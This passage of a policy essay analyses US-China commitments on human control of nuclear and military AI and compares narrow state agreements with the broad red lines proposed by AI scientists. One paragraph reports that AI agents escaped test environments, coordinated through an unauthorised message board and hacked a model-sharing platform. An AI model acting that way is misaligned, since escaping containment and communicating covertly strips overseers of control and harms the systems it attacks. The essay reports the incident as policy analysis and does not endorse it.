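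Jiang's first red line is close to the Lima statement. The ban on autonomous attacks against command systems goes further. The Lima statement rules out letting an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but it doesn't rule out letting one disable the network the other side would use to detect an attack or send orders. A leader who saw that network fail during a crisis might conclude that a strike was coming and that there was little time left to retaliate.

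Such a rule would be even harder to verify than the original promise. The victim of a cyberattack may eventually learn where it came from, but cannot tell from traces on a network whether a person authorized it. A shared definition would settle what the two governments had promised, which the Lima statement never did. Neither government could check from outside, however, whether the other was complying.

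AsiaOne reported that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals, and that the two governments assign responsibility for AI differently. In Beijing, the foreign ministry department that handles nuclear weapons and non-proliferation also covers AI, so China has an office that could negotiate terms like Jiang's. In Washington, the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for AI. The official dialogue had begun among trade officials.

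### Two accounts of Shenzhen

In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, repeated the call for human control and wanted the two countries to discuss global rules, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, on the sidelines of the APEC summit in Shenzhen.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, which requires a person to take part before either country starts a major military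 operation.

The Chinese readout contains no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. He does not mention military decisions, and the readout attributes the point only to him. It also reports no result from the AI dialogue planned for that month.

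The table sets these formulas beside the Lima statement.

| Occasion | Whose account | What it covers | What humans must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both governments | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Control |
| Washington, September 2026 | Xi's public remarks | The development of AI | Control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Chinese readout | AI in general | Control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent | Military decisions by AI, or major military operations | Involvement |

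Bessent's version covers far more than the Lima statement, and a nuclear strike would certainly count as a major military operation. But it requires less human control, since a leader who takes the first option on a screen is involved in the decision, and so, arguably, is an officer who approved an automatic response days earlier. Its scope is also uncertain, because a single drone strike is a military decision but perhaps not a major operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

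The mismatch has two plausible explanations. Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark into a military commitment, an easy mistake or exaggeration to make in a television interview about a successful trip. Alternatively, the presidents may have agreed on the commitment and Beijing left it out. China's main readout of the Lima meeting also omitted military AI, which then appeared in the spokesperson's longer account the next day, so the omission doesn't rule out an agreement. In Lima, though, both governments put the nuclear promise itself in their main texts. Until China confirms it, Bessent's account is weaker evidence of a shared limit than the Lima statement.

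### Russia and the three-leader declaration

Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three presidents issued a four-point joint declaration on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which does not mention AI. On nuclear weapons, the leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a line that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made famous in 1985. They also said that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

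The declaration was an obvious opportunity to bring Russia into the Lima statement, since one added sentence would have been enough. Whether anyone proposed that sentence is unknown. Russia had not been a promising partner. Dean's public request in May 2024 had gone to Russia as well as China, and Sullivan later wrote that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Russia's acceptance would matter a great deal because Russia and the United States hold most of the world's nuclear weapons.

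The planned dialogue may prove more useful than the declaration. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and it suspended its talks with Washington in July 2024. Agreeing to discuss nuclear risk with both countries is therefore a real shift, and AI in nuclear command would fit easily on the agenda. But the declaration sets no date for the dialogue. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) called it symbolic in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, and Putin conceded afterwards that the declaration's aims were not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply.

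### Which steps came from Lima

The clearest follow-ups to the Lima statement are proposals from outside government. AsiaOne describes Jiang's idea as building on the principle that Biden and Xi endorsed, and the two earlier commentaries also started from that principle. The statement gave experts in both countries a sentence that both leaders had already accepted, which is a more useful basis for a proposal than a principle only one side has stated.

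Bessent's account is the hardest case to judge. It extends the principle of the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to military force in general, which is consistent with Lima having been a first step. But in the remarks Reuters quoted, Bessent mentioned neither Lima nor nuclear weapons, and the idea had other sources. A Pentagon directive has required human judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons since 2012, and Chinese officials had been calling for human control of weapons all year. The Lima statement may have made such an agreement easier, but nothing on the public record shows that it did.

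The other steps have clearer origins outside the Lima statement. The AI dialogue revived an idea from the Woodside summit, a year before Lima, and the trade talks led to its first session. The incident channel came out of preparations for the Washington summit, after weeks of public calls for stricter regulation of AI. The memorandum on crisis communication is part of the long effort to keep the two militaries in contact, and the three-leader declaration is part of Trump's push for nuclear arms control. Officials could still use any of these steps to extend the Lima principle if they put it on the agenda. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December 2026.

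## Are narrow limits between states more realistic than the red lines scientists propose?

The Lima statement took two governments more than a year to negotiate and covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI scientists want an international agreement that covers far more, including systems that copy themselves or help people build biological weapons. The narrow approach has been more realistic so far, since only it has produced an agreement. But the two approaches deal with largely different dangers, so success with one is a poor substitute for success with the other.

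### What the scientists propose

In March 2024, leading AI researchers from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on the risks of advanced AI. They agreed on five red lines, which IDAIS published in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Each describes something no AI system should do or be able to do, and none mentions nuclear command.

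The scientists also described how governments might enforce the lines. Each country would register AI models and training runs above a certain level of computing power or capability. Access to global markets would depend on whether an international audit found a country's rules adequate. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a meeting in Venice two months before Lima, repeated that last demand.

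A larger campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 people had signed at the launch, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, and the campaign now counts over 300. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Irish president Mary Robinson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Both AI powers are well represented, but by individuals and organisations rather than governments.

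The campaign endorses no specific red line but gives examples. The first is a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority "or critical command-and-control decisions" to AI. The campaign says the United States and China have already agreed on this principle, but the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The table compares the proposals with what Biden and Xi affirmed.

| What would be forbidden | Beijing red lines | Global Call examples | Lima statement |
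|---|---|---|---|
| AI deciding to use nuclear weapons | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI copying or improving itself without human approval | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI helping to develop weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself | Yes | Yes, in part | No |
| AI unduly increasing its own power and influence | Yes | No | No |
| AI misleading its designers or regulators about these dangers | Yes | No | No |
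| AI that people cannot immediately shut down | No | Yes | No |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | No | Yes | Only for nuclear use |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance with AI | No | Yes | No |

### Where the deadline stands

With less than a month left, governments have not reached the agreement the campaign asked for. The campaign's own timetable was more modest. By the end of 2026, it hoped either for a General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or for a group of willing states to start negotiating a treaty. Its account of progress up to mid-2026 lists six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but no government that has endorsed a specific red line.

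The campaign also says that the same six areas of risk came up independently at every workshop. The Future Society, which helps run the campaign, is more cautious in its report on one of the workshops, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). The report lists seven areas and notes that the specific red lines had notable support but not full consensus. It is also much easier to agree that an area is dangerous than to agree on exactly what to forbid in it.

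Political interest has nevertheless grown quickly. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. That same month, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). The Security Council also held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

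The main obstacle is the US government's opposition to global governance of AI. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But in the same week the White House agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents, so the administration does not object to every AI agreement with a rival.

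On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Even if states meet his target, the framework will come almost a year after the campaign's deadline, and a framework for managing risks does not have to prohibit anything.

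### The case for narrow limits

A government can keep a promise about its nuclear weapons without relying on companies' cooperation or other countries' laws, because it owns the weapons and commands the people who would fire them. This is one reason to think nuclear use is a better subject for an agreement than AI in general.

Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reaches a similar conclusion from the state of arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended that spring without an agreed document. The centre doubts that the Cold War model of arms control can work for three nuclear peers. But concern about AI has created momentum for cooperation, and the centre wants nuclear risk reduction to "piggyback" on it. It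 thinks there may be more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field.

It also answers the common objection that AI changes too fast for diplomacy. It argues that the pace that matters is how fast armed forces can absorb AI, which is slow enough that an agreement reached now would stay relevant for years. This is persuasive for launch systems, which militaries change cautiously, but less so for the chatbot a staff officer uses to draft an analysis. Shanahan worries about this kind of indirect route into nuclear decisions. Limits on such chatbots would also involve the companies that make them, and governments would lose much of the advantage they have when limiting weapons they control.

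The number of parties also matters. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends keeping the planned channel bilateral because the two countries lead in frontier AI, and because fewer parties are easier to coordinate and bring fewer competing agendas. The same reasoning applies to the Lima statement, because Biden and Xi could settle it without satisfying Russia, which had opposed similar language elsewhere.

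Because the statement was bilateral, it did not commit Russia or any other nuclear-armed state, and a mistaken launch by one of them could be as disastrous as one by the United States or China. Other states can adopt a bilateral rule later, but the three-leader declaration in Shenzhen did not extend this one.

A further argument is that both sides gain from avoiding a war neither wants, so each has to trust only the other's wish to survive, not its good intentions. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, writes that the United States and China share concerns about AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons, despite their fierce competition. She points to a position paper China published in 2021, three years before the Lima statement, in which it recognised that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

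But Lonergan also says that this shared interest weakens when a limit would affect something useful, because AI promises military advantages in intelligence, targeting and command. She judges the measures agreed in September 2026 as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, since they would not restrain innovation or alter the balance of AI power and have no means of enforcement or verification. By that standard, the Lima statement is worth having even if it changed neither side's plans, but its supporters cannot then also present it as proof that the two countries will accept real restraint.

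### The case for broad red lines

States agree most readily on what they would do anyway. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a former White House official recalls suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States declare it would not use AI for nuclear decision-making. By the official's account, Defense Department staff reacted with "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" The commitment got into the nuclear policy review partly because the staff had more important things to argue about. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further, arguing that the use of nuclear weapons will always ultimately depend on human decisions about politics and war. If that is right, the Lima statement forbids something that would not have happened anyway.

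But the official in the same anecdote also says that within a few years the idea went from seeming odd to being a high-level risk that everyone thinks about daily. A promise is easiest to make before anyone wants to break it, so governments may be wise to make it then. A similar objection applies to broad red lines. Few companies would admit to wanting an AI that deceives its developers or replicates without permission, and several already have internal policies on such dangers. In both cases, the hard part is setting and enforcing a limit that someone would otherwise cross.

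A more serious complaint is that the Lima statement binds no AI developer. A company could train and release a system that helps amateurs make a pathogen without either government violating the statement. The IDAIS scientists would put the burden of proof on developers, requiring evidence that a system is safe before it is deployed. The Lima statement has no such requirement.

Governments can regulate their own companies without a treaty. Campaigners respond that companies could then move to countries with weaker rules, so the rules need to match. This is a good argument, but it means the broader red lines need the consent of the United States and China, where the leading developers are, and the Trump administration has publicly refused.

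The Lima statement also leaves out the dangers that worry many scientists most, some of which are no longer hypothetical. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's scientific panel on AI described how a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its test environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident involved no nuclear weapons, so human control of them would not have prevented it.

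However, broad limits are harder to write. The Beijing red line on power-seeking depends on the word "unduly", and two governments could easily disagree about what counts as undue. The red line on cyberattacks covers those that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, so officials might not know whether a system had crossed it until they had added up the damage. The scientists recognised the problem and called for methods to make the lines testable before systems come close to them. The Lima statement also has undefined terms, but it concerns one identifiable decision, whether to use nuclear weapons.

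Michael Horowitz, who directs Perry World House, has a different objection to sweeping plans. He argued in June 2025 that treating AI like nuclear proliferation inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors, according to the summary in AI Frontiers' *Michael C. Horowitz*. Supporters of red lines can reply that sector-specific rules may miss a general-purpose system that causes harm in several sectors at once.

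### The hotline and the test ban

Supporters of small first steps have an appealing precedent in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963, their governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. Less than seven weeks later, on 5 August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

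The fright over the Cuban missile crisis helped to produce both the hotline and the test ban treaty that followed, and negotiations on a test ban had begun in 1958. The order of the two agreements therefore doesn't show that the hotline led to the treaty. Their history suggests instead that frightened leaders can move quickly if they have already done years of preparatory work. The United States and China have had no comparable scare over AI, and two years after Lima they have a planned incident channel but no binding limit.

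Campaigners also helped bring about the test ban. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public in many countries, and in 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling presented the UN with a petition for a ban that more than 9,000 scientists had signed. Governments negotiated the treaty, but scientists had spent years building political pressure against tests.

Verification shaped what the governments could agree on. Each side could detect tests in the air from outside the other's territory. Underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on inspections, so the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed only in 1996 and has still not entered into force. Both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before. A narrow limit can therefore divert an activity without reducing it. A state could similarly keep a person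 at the launch decision while handing more and more of the preceding work to software, and no outside sensor could detect the change.

Moscow and Washington used the 1963 hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, and it proved useful. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) examines why Beijing, by contrast, ignores Washington's calls. That habit would defeat the purpose of any AI channel modelled on the hotline.

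### The landmine treaty

The Global Call for AI Red Lines prefers another precedent, the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, as evidence that middle powers and civil society can create binding law when the largest military powers refuse to join. A coalition of charities started work on a ban in 1992. After UN talks that required consensus produced only weak restrictions, Canada invited willing governments in October 1996 to return and sign a complete ban by the end of the following year. In December 1997, 122 states did so. This history is encouraging for the AI campaign, which set a deadline about as short.

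The United States, Russia and China did not join the treaty. It still affected how some non-members behaved, and the United States has used almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991. But the norm against mines has weakened. Russia has laid mines on a large scale in Ukraine, and Biden approved sending American mines there within days of the Lima meeting. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all worried about Russia, have since left the treaty.

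Landmines are a poor comparison for AI because dozens of countries made, stored or laid them, so a treaty without the great powers could still help clear fields and save lives. Only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems. If every country except the United States and China banned self-replicating AI, the developers most likely to create it would still be free to do so at home.

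A coalition might still put pressure on developers whose own governments refuse to join, since companies want to sell abroad. The proposal to make market access depend on meeting common standards might be the campaign's best chance of doing so. It would not apply to systems that companies keep for their own use or that governments build for their armed forces.

### Do the two routes compete?

Narrow limits and broader red lines compete for diplomats' time, and a government could use a narrow agreement as an excuse to refuse a broader one. There is little sign that the Lima statement has hurt efforts to agree on red lines. The campaign for red lines cites it as evidence that rivals can agree, and the Trump administration's opposition to global rules has other causes.

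Supporters of each approach are also borrowing from the other. Jiang used the campaign's term, "red lines", in proposals for a bilateral agreement, and the IDAIS scientists narrowed their focus at their fifth meeting, in London. Their declaration, described in Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, concentrates on cyber and biological misuse and treats loss of control as a future challenge. Misuse by criminals or terrorists threatens both governments, so it may be a better subject for a second agreement than limits on their own forces.

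If unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts had helped make the Lima statement possible, that would be stronger evidence that the routes support each other. The talks had been going on long enough to do so, since the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue was five years old when the presidents met in Peru. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman, who has taken part in that dialogue for seven years. A contributor to the CISS report writes that several such dialogues continued quietly as relations worsened, and that they covered the meaning of terms, confidence-building measures and particular risks.

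On the second day of the Beijing meeting, eight months before Lima, the IDAIS scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This shows that Chinese officials were willing to hear proposals for limits on AI, but it does not explain the Lima statement, because nuclear command was not on the scientists' list.

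None of these accounts traces the sentence that Biden and Xi affirmed to an unofficial dialogue. AsiaOne's report on the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue's influence on official talks describes its role in September 2026, not before Lima. The sentence also has a well-documented official history, from a suggestion inside the White House in 2021 to the American commitment of 2022 and Dean's public request to Beijing in May 2024. The dialogues may still have helped by making the idea familiar to Chinese experts and letting them question it in private. Showing that they did more would require a negotiator's account or a dialogue paper that proposed the promise before Washington adopted it.
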